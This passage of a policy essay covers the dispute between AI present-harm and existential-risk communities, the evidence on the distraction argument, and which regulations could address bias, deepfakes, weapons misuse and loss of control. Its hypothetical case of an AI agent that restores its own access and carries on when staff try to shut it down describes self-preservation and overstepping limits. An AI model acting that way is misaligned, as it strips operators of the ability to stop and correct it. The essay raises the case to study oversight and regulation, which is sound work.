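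If that is right, a present-harm researcher has a strong reason to refuse an alliance even when both communities make the same demands. A joint campaign would give credibility to the people causing the harm, which they would use to present themselves as guardians of humanity.

Ozy Brennan, who defends several of these movements, sees some use in the label. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan gives the example of Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will decide much of the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. An outsider needs to know these shared assumptions to follow the argument.

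Brennan argues that people who share some premises shouldn't be treated as believers in a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Torres also relies heavily on philosophers' thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths, and Brennan finds little evidence that anyone acts on them. Many people who accept some of the arguments stop well before the alarming conclusions, though Brennan admits they can seldom say why. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left, and want the left to have its own futurism. The title of their reply, which Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) links to, mentions both "conspiracy theories" and the attack on TESCREAL.

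An idea's origins, like a conflict of interest, are poor evidence about whether it is true, but the paper also has an argument that doesn't depend on origins. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres say that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Engineers can test a program that detects tumours because they know what it is for and where hospitals will use it, but a system meant for everything has no defined set of uses to test. They conclude that companies should build well-defined tools.

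MIRI would put this differently, but it has also concluded that developers cannot establish what a very capable general system will do. Brennan notes that Torres, a leading critic of the existential-risk community, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes further than the pause letter's proposal.

### The distraction argument

The complaint about distraction is older than the letters. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study of interviews from 2022, participants worried that stories about superintelligence drew attention from pressing issues. After the letters, the complaint became the present-harm community's usual answer, and critics were still making it in the autumn of 2026.

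The distraction argument at its strongest is that institutions can attend to only so much, and people take cues from each other about what matters, so one dramatic subject can crowd out the rest. Joy Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention. People already harmed by AI, who seldom have lobbyists, would be the first to lose them.

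Häggström points out that news about extinction might also increase attention to bias, because it could make people take all of AI's effects on society more seriously. If the total attention to those effects is fixed, however, more for extinction means less for bias. Which of these happens is an empirical question. Brauner and Chan made a related reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023), arguing that work on current problems could help to prevent the extreme ones.

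Häggström also looked for existential-risk researchers who tell the other side to be quiet, and found few. Nearly all the calls to step back came from the ethics side. However, the existential-risk community had just been on front pages around the world, so it had less reason to complain about a lack of attention.

The strength of the distraction charge depends largely on whether the existential danger is real. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, any public money spent on it is wasted, even if work on bias loses nothing. If the danger is real, some loss elsewhere may be justified. Critics who say "distraction" often mean that the danger is not real, and no study of attention can settle that. But the charge also includes four claims that can be tested: that talk of existential risk reduces public concern about present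 harms, that it draws away money and talent, that it takes up legislators' time, and that it helps companies avoid accountability.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

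Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about immediate harms such as bias, and one about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

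Each change in the table is the effect of the existential headlines on the average rating. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they ran many tests, and some tests will give low values by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
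|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
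| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the seven rows on immediate harm, but only one is negative. In the second study, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study asked the same question of more people and found a small change in the opposite direction. The drop was probably due to chance, but the paper's title is a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi call mixed.

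Participants also worried more about immediate harms to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms and more likely to do so, but they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact. The similar impact ratings are odd if one outcome is the end of humanity, and they suggest that many participants did not have a very definite catastrophe in mind.

On the existential-risk side, the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read five headlines and answered straight afterwards, which is very different from years of news coverage. A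 rating scale also lets people score everything highly, whereas the critics worry about situations in which somebody has to choose.

A smaller experiment points the same way. In a 2023 study, reported in a forum post and cited by Häggström, Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. Those who had thought about safety first were no less concerned about bias and gave somewhat more support to policies against it, with a standardised effect of 0.23. Thinking about bias first did not significantly raise support for safety policy. With so few participants, the study is only weak evidence that thinking about safety increases support for policies against bias.

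Häggström also describes a review by Grunewald (2023), which looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory. After the spring of 2023, Google searches for well-known present-harm researchers and organisations were mostly as common as before or more common, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. In Grunewald's statistical model, greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. But ChatGPT had also made people curious about everything to do with AI, and no model of search data can fully separate its effect from that of the letters.

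Existential risk may be too unpopular a subject to distract many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, which forces a choice that a rating scale does not. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

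The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They worry about extinction themselves and were looking for a better way to get the public to demand regulation, so they had an interest in finding a message that works but little reason to want their own main concern to come last. The result is also awkward for the present-harm community, because inequality, which is central to its diagnosis, did poorly too. Respondents only chose between sentences on a screen, and the test did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a representative. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics.

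### Money and talent

Grunewald compared grants made before and after the letters. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

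These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely, but they cover only a handful of organisations, and foundations often decide on grants many months ahead. The two communities also get much of their private money from different donors, so effective altruist funders would perhaps never have paid for bias audits. Competition is more plausible for public research money and for people. A computer science graduate who takes a well-paid fellowship in AI safety might otherwise have studied discrimination or joined a bank. Grunewald had no data on such choices, and neither survey experiment is relevant to them.

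### Legislators' time

Parliamentary time is limited, so one agenda is more likely to crowd out another there than in a survey. In autumn 2023, the US government's main order on AI covered both the present-harm and existential-risk agendas, while a British summit devoted most of its risk sessions to catastrophe. Grunewald counted the order as evidence against distraction and the summit as weak evidence for it. The order shows that a government can address both agendas, but nobody knows how strong the order's sections on discrimination would have been without the letters.

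Some legislators heeded the warning. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee's list of those problems included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, so even lawmakers who accepted the argument did not necessarily turn to discrimination or labour. To test whether the letters shifted legislators' attention, researchers would need to count hearings, witnesses and staff time before and after the letters. Public surveys cannot replace those counts, because lobbyists and committee chairs decide much of what a legislature discusses.

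### Accountability

The claim that talk of extinction helps companies avoid accountability is the hardest to test, partly because it combines several mechanisms. Besides attracting investors and diverting regulators, such talk might lead people to blame the machine for what its maker did, as Gebru and colleagues feared. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds a geopolitical version, arguing that the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms because they wanted to win a race to AGI. That would explain why governments go easy on companies, but it depends on the belief that AGI is near and valuable. Someone can believe that without fearing extinction, and many people who do fear extinction want to stop the race.

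Not every large AI company has warned of extinction, which suggests that such warnings are not simply good for business. Meta's leaders did not sign the May statement. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument himself, warning against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Companies apparently find both positions useful, so a critic cannot tell whose interests an argument serves just by noting that an executive has made it.

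Researchers could fairly easily test whether talk of "digital minds" shifts blame from companies to machines. They could describe the same harm to two groups, once as an AI's decision and once as something a company's product did, and ask who should pay. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in their second study how powerful AI seemed, but did not ask about blame. For now, the text of the two open letters offers rough evidence. The March letter called for liability, outside audits and new regulators, all of which would make companies more accountable. The companies' chief executives signed the May statement, which contained no demands on them.

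## The case that different harms need the same regulation, 2023–2024

The pause letter and the reply to it shared several demands. From 2023, some writers saw this overlap as more than coincidence. Stix and Maas had hoped that people with different reasons would support the same policies. The later writers claimed that the reasons largely overlapped too, because bias, misinformation, terrorist misuse and loss of control all come partly from the way companies build and sell AI. They argued that rules changing how companies behave would therefore reduce all four, and nobody would need to decide which was worst.

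### The argument from shared causes

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different AI harms share causes. Nobody fully understands how the systems reach their outputs, companies release them in haste, and developers don't pay for most of the damage.
2. Legal duties on developers, such as testing and liability, would weaken these causes.
3. Weakening a cause reduces every harm it contributes to.
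4. Therefore, the same duties on developers would reduce all the harms.

Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, gave examples for the first premise. One was a system meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used the past cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the system underestimated how ill they were. This is the same kind of mistake as rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no mess.

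Their examples of haste were Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users after a rushed release, and the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgment with risk profiles for efficiency. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. On opacity, the European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's law, notes that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision. MIRI's fear that engineers grow systems they don't understand is based on the same fact.

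Misuse is harder to fit into this premise, because the system does what its user asks. But a chatbot's developer probably trained it to refuse to help terrorists, so if it helps one, that is another failure to make a system behave as intended. If the developer never tried to train it to refuse, haste or the lack of any penalty may explain why. The premise is weakest for systems such as voice-cloning services, which can produce a convincing fake of a politician while working as advertised.

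The bigger gap in the argument is the step from shared causes to shared duties. Haste contributes to both car crashes and kitchen fires, but a speed limit prevents only the crashes. A broad cause takes many forms, and any one duty acts on only some of them. Brauner and Chan accepted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and claimed only that common causes leave a lot of room for cooperation.

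Someone who doubts the existential danger can also make this argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that an AI disaster is more likely to come from a flawed, not very intelligent system, such as one connected to nuclear weapons, than from a superintelligence. If so, working on present problems such as the military misuse of AI would also be the best protection against the worst outcomes.

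### Borrowing from the other side

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page note from 2023, endorsed three policies that others had proposed to address present harms. Two came from a brief on "general-purpose AI" (models that can do many tasks) published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Gebru and Hanna, both severe critics of the existential-risk community, had helped lead the work on the brief.

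The first policy was liability. The AI Now Institute wanted to stop developers from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the smaller businesses that build products on their models. The Center for AI Safety agreed, because liability could compensate victims of bias and misinformation and would also make companies consider safety early.

The second was regulation of both how companies develop models, including their choice of training data, and how customers use them. The centre thought this could reduce bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work, and might keep systems from learning the wrong goals. It did not explain how inspecting data would reveal a wrong goal, which often comes from the way developers score a system's behaviour. It also hoped that data rules would slow research into more capable AI, which campaigners against bias may not want.

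The third policy, from the draft EU AI Act, was human oversight, which would let a person override a harmful decision. The centre expected overseers to catch biased or false outputs now and to switch off dangerous systems later.

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio also called in 2023 for one regulatory framework for all of AI's harms, with human rights at its core. He pointed out that governments can apply licensing, monitoring, reporting and auditing to any dangerous technology, even before they know what form it will take. In testimony to the US Senate that July, Bengio (2023) asked for rules covering "all current and anticipated risks", with more scrutiny for more severe ones. This gives a regulator a way to divide its time, but it requires ranking the harms, and Buolamwini objected to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones.

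### A common list and a common opponent

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, relied less on shared causes. Both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and they had talked to advocates across the range of opinion. They looked for measures that would satisfy "doomers" and "ethicists" on their own terms, which is close to what Stix and Maas had recommended. Their list was:

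- **Expertise in government:** better salaries, faster hiring and proper budgets for the agencies that would regulate AI.
- **Measurement:** research into reproducible tests, since companies could choose whichever figures made their products look good.
- **Third-party audits:** certification of some of the AI that federal agencies buy, and a public body to supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial audits.
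- **Incident tracking:** a public system with the power to investigate, like those in aviation and cybersecurity.
- **Disclosure:** information about training data, internal test results and how a company manages risk.
- **Liability:** a clear rule about who pays when an AI system does damage.

They admitted that none of the measures would be easy and that the list was not a full programme for governing AI. Nearly all the measures would help governments find out what is happening, and far fewer would restrict what companies may do, which is probably why both communities could accept the list.

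*The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 essay in Transformer by a self-described member of the safety community, gave a more political reason to cooperate. It argued that companies lobbying on AI benefited whenever the two communities fought each other. IBM had about ten full-time lobbyists working on AI and Meta had thirty. Two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. OpenAI had publicly asked for regulation while lobbying to weaken the EU's law.

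The companies' allies sometimes treated the two communities as one. Andreessen's manifesto put both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner warned that Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and made little progress on any of them.

A common opponent gives the two communities a good reason to stop undermining each other in front of legislators, even if the harms have no causes in common. But two groups that want to defeat the same lobbyist can still want different laws. Industry was not a single opponent either, since the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly supported government licensing of advanced models, a proposal that many people in the present-harm community distrusted.

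### Four cases

Whether the same duties really cover different harms is easier to judge with specific cases:

- **A biased hiring tool.** A software firm sells employers a program that scores job applications, and it marks women down.
- **A faked election message.** Two days before a vote, someone uses a voice-cloning service to make a recording in which a candidate withdraws from the race.
- **A terrorist seeking weapons help.** A user asks a general-purpose model for help in making a biological weapon.
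- **An agent its operator cannot stop.** A company gives an AI agent a long task on its computers. When staff try to shut it down, it restores its own access and carries on.

The table gives one plausible design for each policy in each case. For liability, the test is whatever a court would examine.

| Policy | Case | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What is tested | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
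| Liability | Hiring tool | Employer, perhaps also vendor | A rejected applicant sues | Hiring rates by group, and whether a fairer method existed | Compensation and a new method |
| | Election message | The faker, perhaps also the voice service | The candidate sues | Whether the recording deceives people or is satire | Compensation, usually after the vote |
| | Weapons help | The attacker, and a careless developer | An attack | Whether reasonable safeguards would have blocked the help | Compensation, up to the developer's assets |
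| | Unstoppable agent | Developer and operator | Damage by the agent | Precautions taken before the agent started | Compensation, up to the firms' assets |
| Third-party audit | Hiring tool | Employer or vendor | Use in hiring | Scores and hiring rates by group | Correction or withdrawal |
| | Election message | Voice service | Release or major update | Whether it will copy a politician's voice without consent | Blocks on such requests |
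| | Weapons help | Model developer | A planned release | How much the model adds to what a novice could already find | Stronger safeguards or no release |
| | Unstoppable agent | Model developer | First use inside the company | Whether it evades monitoring or resists shutdown | Fewer permissions, or no use |
| Incident reporting | Hiring tool | Employer and vendor | Evidence of unequal scores | Whether other customers see the same pattern | Warning to customers, review of past rejections |
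| | Election message | Platform and voice service | Discovery of the fake | Where it came from and who has heard it | Public correction |
| | Weapons help | Model developer | A serious attempt, even a failed one | What the model revealed | Confidential alert to police and other developers |
| | Unstoppable agent | Developer or operator | Any resistance to a stop command | How it got round the controls | Shutdown of similar agents until repaired |
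| Transparency | Hiring tool | Employer | Scoring of an applicant | Whether the applicant gets a usable explanation | Right to appeal |
| | Election message | Voice service and platform | Creation or posting of the recording | Whether the label survives copying | Label or removal |
| | Weapons help | Model developer | A planned release | Whether the regulator has the full safety results | Order to disclose, fine |
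| | Unstoppable agent | Model developer | Start of internal use | Whether reports match what the agent can do | Inspection, fine |
| Human oversight | Hiring tool | Employer | Each proposed rejection | Whether reviewers ever overrule the score | New decision |
| | Election message | Platform | A complaint or rapid spread | Speed and accuracy of reviewers | Label or removal |
| | Weapons help | Model developer | A request that a filter flags | Whether reviewers recognise danger | Blocked account, report to police |
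| | Unstoppable agent | Operator | A high-risk action | Whether staff can stop it in a drill | Loss of access before it resumes |
| Public-sector expertise | Hiring tool | Employment regulator | A complaint or inspection | Whether staff can repeat the bias test | Order or lawsuit |
| | Election message | Election authority | A suspected fake | Whether staff can check it within hours | Official correction |
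| | Weapons help | Security agency | A new frontier model | Whether staff can measure weapons help safely | Private warning or restriction |
| | Unstoppable agent | Technical regulator | A more autonomous model | Whether staff can check the developer's controls | Order to contain or pause |

All six policies have some use in all four cases, which supports the communities' common list. The cases are weaker support for the conclusion about "the same duties on developers", because the party with the duty changes. An employer decides how to use a hiring score, and a platform decides what happens to a viral recording. The developer of a powerful model is the main target only in the other two cases.

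### Audits and incident reports

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough criticism of the common response in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They wrote that a proposal can go wrong through a "regulatory mismatch," in which a rule does not reduce the harm it targets, or a "value conflict," in which a rule that serves one goal damages another. They thought that proposals claiming to fix safety, bias, accuracy and privacy all at once ignored such conflicts, and warned that AI regulation cannot be "all things to all people."

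One of their examples is a New York City law that makes employers audit their hiring software. The audit relies on a rule of thumb from the federal employment commission, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is a sign of discrimination. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female ones, the women's rate is 76% of the men's and the tool fails. If the employer interviews two more women, the tool passes.

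The rule does not address whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job, or whether a fairer tool would work as well. Guha and colleagues note that companies often satisfy it by discarding information closely linked to sex or race, which may include the best evidence of who would do the job well. Auditors also need applicants' demographic data to detect bias, but privacy law may restrict their access to it. Expertise in these issues would not help an auditor find out whether an AI agent resists shutdown.

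Even so, Guha and colleagues supported third-party audits and incident reporting. One of them, Deborah Raji, was among those Transformer had named as critics of the safety community. Their support is better evidence of common ground than the approval of people already looking for an alliance. Like Arnold and Toner, they proposed a supervisory body modelled on the accounting board. They also suggested paying auditors from a common pool, so that an auditor would not depend on the company it inspects.

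They favoured incident reports because a government cannot write a suitable rule for a harm it has not noticed. One office could collect all four kinds of report, even if specialists handled them separately, but it would receive more information about some harms than others. A recording of a candidate attracts attention at once. A woman whom the hiring tool scores badly gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, so someone has to compare many applicants before there is an incident to report. Reports about the agent would need to include near misses, because waiting for serious damage may be too late.

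### Oversight, transparency and expertise

Human oversight is the requirement that transfers worst from one harm to another. It works for the hiring tool if reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the score. In the election and weapons cases, the danger comes from the person already in charge. Oversight then has to mean that a company monitors its customers, which the present-harm community may oppose as surveillance. If an agent no longer responds to its operator's commands, a right to intervene is useless. The useful duty is for the operator to show beforehand, in a drill, that the stop command works.

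Different people need different kinds of transparency. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that she can use in an appeal, and a voter needs a label on an AI-generated recording. A regulator needs the detailed results of weapons tests, which the public should not have. On labels, Guha and colleagues report wide disagreement about whether anyone can reliably watermark AI output, particularly text, and a determined faker will look for a tool that adds no mark.

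The law may also limit the remedy. More than half of US states have passed rules on deceptive AI material in campaigns, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*. But federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's rules because they could suppress parody and satire, a kind of problem that bias audits don't raise.

Expertise in government is the easiest policy for both communities to support, because every other policy in the table depends on it. It was also scarce. The US Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney, and the department had asked for 24 more staff. But different harms require different experts, and a statistician who can find bias in hiring data may know nothing about viruses. The two communities could lobby together for a larger budget and then compete over whom to hire. Guha and colleagues counted at least eight federal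 agencies with some authority over AI, and advised against merging their work into one "superregulator".

Together, the cases support shared institutions more than shared standards. An incident database, a supervisor for auditors and a well-staffed civil service can each deal with several harms, but the pass marks for a hiring tool and an AI agent have to be justified separately.

ITIF, a think tank that dislikes heavy regulation, went further. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* sorts 28 worries about AI by the response each deserves and recommends AI-specific regulation for only four. It assigns election deepfakes and help with bioweapons to general laws that do not single out AI, and both discrimination and superintelligence to non-regulatory measures. The paper is a useful reminder that a harm involving AI may not need an AI law, but its sorting depends on how serious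 ITIF thinks each worry is. Its heading for superintelligence is that AI may become "God-Like", and a reader who finds loss of control plausible would sort that worry differently.

### A compute threshold catches one model and misses another

A law must also say which systems it covers, and one way is to set a compute threshold. For example, a law could require safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). By a common estimate, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

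A frontier model might have one trillion parameters and train on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is three times the threshold, so the law applies. A small hiring model might have 100 million parameters and train on one billion tokens:

6 × 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The hiring tool is about 170 million times too small to meet the law's threshold, so the law doesn't cover it, however many women it rejects. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many student projects and harmless programs.

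The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that produced 40,000 candidate molecules above a chosen level of toxicity in less than six hours on a company's own server. A compute threshold would be no more likely to cover that system than to cover the hiring tool. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes less reliable.

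In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested a very high compute threshold only as a first way to identify models that might be dangerous, before testing. They did not offer it as a remedy for biased hiring, and they deliberately excluded narrow systems, even dangerous ones, which they thought other laws should cover. They described frontier regulation as "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

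The obvious trigger for regulating the hiring tool is its use. A law can apply to any system that ranks job applicants, whatever its size. The EU classes CV-sorting software as high-risk on this basis, although *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for such systems will start 16 months later than planned. A trigger based on use would miss a frontier model that its developer is still running only in-house. If an employer ranks applicants with a frontier model, both triggers apply, but passing a weapons test does not show that the model treats women fairly.

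One statute could contain both triggers and even require similar steps for each: testing the system, reporting the result and fixing what fails. The supporters would then share a procedure, but they would still need separate definitions, tests and probably regulators.

### When the damage is larger than the firm

Liability seems more general, because a court can apply the same principle, that whoever causes the damage pays, to a rejected applicant and to the victims of an attack. This gives companies a reason to prevent damage, although they cannot pay more than they have.

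Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the developer is worth $50 billion, the most it can lose is $50 billion, and its own expected loss is:

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The company therefore faces a twentieth of the expected damage. A $200 million safeguard that removed the danger completely would be worth buying for society, because it costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, but the company would pay four times what it expects to save. A conscientious board might buy the safeguard anyway, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to. If the damage were human extinction, that threat would give it no reason at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

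Liability is weak for the hiring tool because the damage is too hard to see, whereas in the first example it is too large to pay for. Suppose the tool's vendor has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in provable losses. The expected damage is $500,000, which the vendor can easily afford to pay. But if only a tenth of the victims find out and win their cases, the vendor expects to lose only $50,000.

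Under American discrimination law, an employer can defend a hiring method by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. The applicant must then prove that a less discriminatory method would have served that purpose equally well, which is difficult when the vendor treats its program as a trade secret. The Institute for Law & AI adds that people with small losses or no money for lawyers often get nothing from a system that relies on lawsuits. It also notes that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

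The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, proposed different rules for different systems. In a position paper on a draft EU directive, Fernandez (2023) recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI, meaning that the provider would pay for damage even if it had not been careless. For other high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, a victim would still need to allege a fault, but the provider would have to prove that it had not committed one. This second rule would help the rejected applicant a lot. Strict liability would make it easier to win a case against the developer of a general-purpose model, but the calculation above already assumes that the victims win, and a $50 billion company still could not pay $1 trillion.

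Governments could require companies to carry insurance. Hardly any insurer could cover $1 trillion in damages, but one that covered even part of it would want to inspect the model. Courts could also award extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay while they still can. For the largest harms, though, a rule that prevents the release of an unsafe model is more useful than liability. People who support liability for both communities' reasons may therefore need to support testing models as well.

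### Open models

Some demands conflict, most clearly over open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them or prevent users from removing the safeguards, which worries people concerned about terrorists using AI. Outside researchers who want to check the same model for bias have reason to want the weights published, since they can then download a copy and run as many tests as they like without asking the company. Openness also lets more people build AI, which may limit the power of the largest firms.

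Guha and colleagues questioned how much a ban on open models would improve safety. They discussed an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic and received worrying answers within an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia. They thought that inspecting laboratories and the companies that make DNA might prevent more attacks than restricting models would, and that attackers could use smaller or closed models if open ones were banned.

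Models have become far more capable since that comparison, so it is poor evidence about what a 2026 model would add. An auditor still needs to know how much extra help the model gives. If it gives very little, a ban prevents outside research for almost no benefit. If it gives a lot, better control of laboratories is still worth having, but is a weak reason to publish the model.

One compromise is to give independent researchers secure access to a closed model, with legal protection if they criticise it. A bias researcher could then do most of her work without the weights becoming public. This would not satisfy someone who objects to a few companies owning the technology. A government could also allow open release only for models that pass a test for weapons risks, which would leave most small models open. The existential-risk community would have to accept that some tests will miss dangers.

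### Licences

Licensing raises the same worry about power. A developer would need official permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before training it. Anderljung and colleagues considered this as one way to enforce safety standards. In the case of the agent that nobody can stop, licensing has an advantage over compensation because the state can refuse permission before any harm occurs.

But large companies can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, while smaller competitors may not be able to. An existing firm might gladly accept the cost of a rule that keeps others out, and Guha and colleagues suspected that some corporate support for licensing reflected this. A policy brief from Stanford HAI on their work warned that a licensing scheme could leave the market to "a handful of well-resourced companies" and hinder useful safety research.

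Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone from needing a licence, including universities and start-ups with small models. The exemption would do less for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. Competition authorities could deal with market power separately, but the present-harm community would have to trust them to do it.

Bengio's more radical answer was to put the most powerful systems under the control of international organisations that serve no single company or country. That would address the objection about corporate power better than a licence does, but governments would have to agree on much more.

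### Publishing the results

Accountability and security conflict over publication, as in the example of the lawyer and the researcher who wanted the same audit bill. Secrecy would also leave the public unable to tell whether the regulator did its job. In cybersecurity, researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. That works less well for weapons advice, because nobody can repair a copy of an open-weight model already on an attacker's computer, and the advice stays useful after the chatbot stops giving it.

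Most of this conflict disappears if the rules treat bias tests and weapons tests separately. Bias results contain nothing that helps a terrorist, so regulators can publish them in full. For weapons tests, they could publish who did the testing, how long it took and whether the model passed, and keep the questions and answers confidential. Regulators should decide which tests get this confidentiality, since a company with an embarrassing result has an incentive to call it dangerous. They should also have to justify each decision to withhold information, because, as Guha and colleagues point out, greater access has often helped people find risks and improve systems in both cybersecurity and bias research.

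### Rules for models and rules for uses

The most general conflict is over where in the supply chain a rule should apply. The Institute for Law & AI describes rules for chips and cloud computing as blunt, because they affect medical research and weapons research alike. Rules for employers or platforms can be more precise, because those organisations know what a system is for. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the institute quotes, argue against rules for models on the grounds that "AI safety is not a model property". For example, the same cloned voice can be used to commit fraud, make a joke or help someone who has lost the ability to speak.

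This argument is strong for the hiring tool and the faked message. But the terrorist already has the model's advice by the time anyone knows how the model is being used, and the dangerous use of the agent might be an ordinary task inside the company that built it. These last two cases need some control over the model itself.

Like the existential-risk community, the present-harm community has supported rules for models, not only for their uses. The AI Now Institute had argued that the risks of general-purpose models could not be dealt with only at the point of use, because developers would then profit while their customers took the blame. The Center for AI Safety could therefore draw on its argument. However, AI Now also wanted the law to cover a wide range of technologies, and it warned in the same brief that narrow tests could become "a superficial checkbox exercise". Anderljung and colleagues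 wanted to concentrate on a small number of very large models. Both groups would regulate developers, but legislators would still have to decide which ones to cover.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* calls the choice between present and emerging risks "not a question of either/or". Addressing both may take several laws. The Institute for Law & AI expects lawmakers to need many separate bills and thinks the label "AI legislation" hides this from them. The communities could still cooperate by supporting each other's bills, with one side campaigning for hiring audits and the other for tests of frontier models. The harms need not share a cause for this to work, but each side must put effort into a law it considers secondary and trust the other to return the favour even after the other's own bill has passed.

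## Government programmes that covered both kinds of harm, 2023–2025

In late 2023, governments offered the two communities programmes that covered both sets of concerns, and supporting these took less trust than supporting each other's bills. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, Britain opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two days later, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December. All three programmes have changed a good deal since, and the rules on discrimination have mostly fared worse than those on weapons and cyberattacks.

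### The American order

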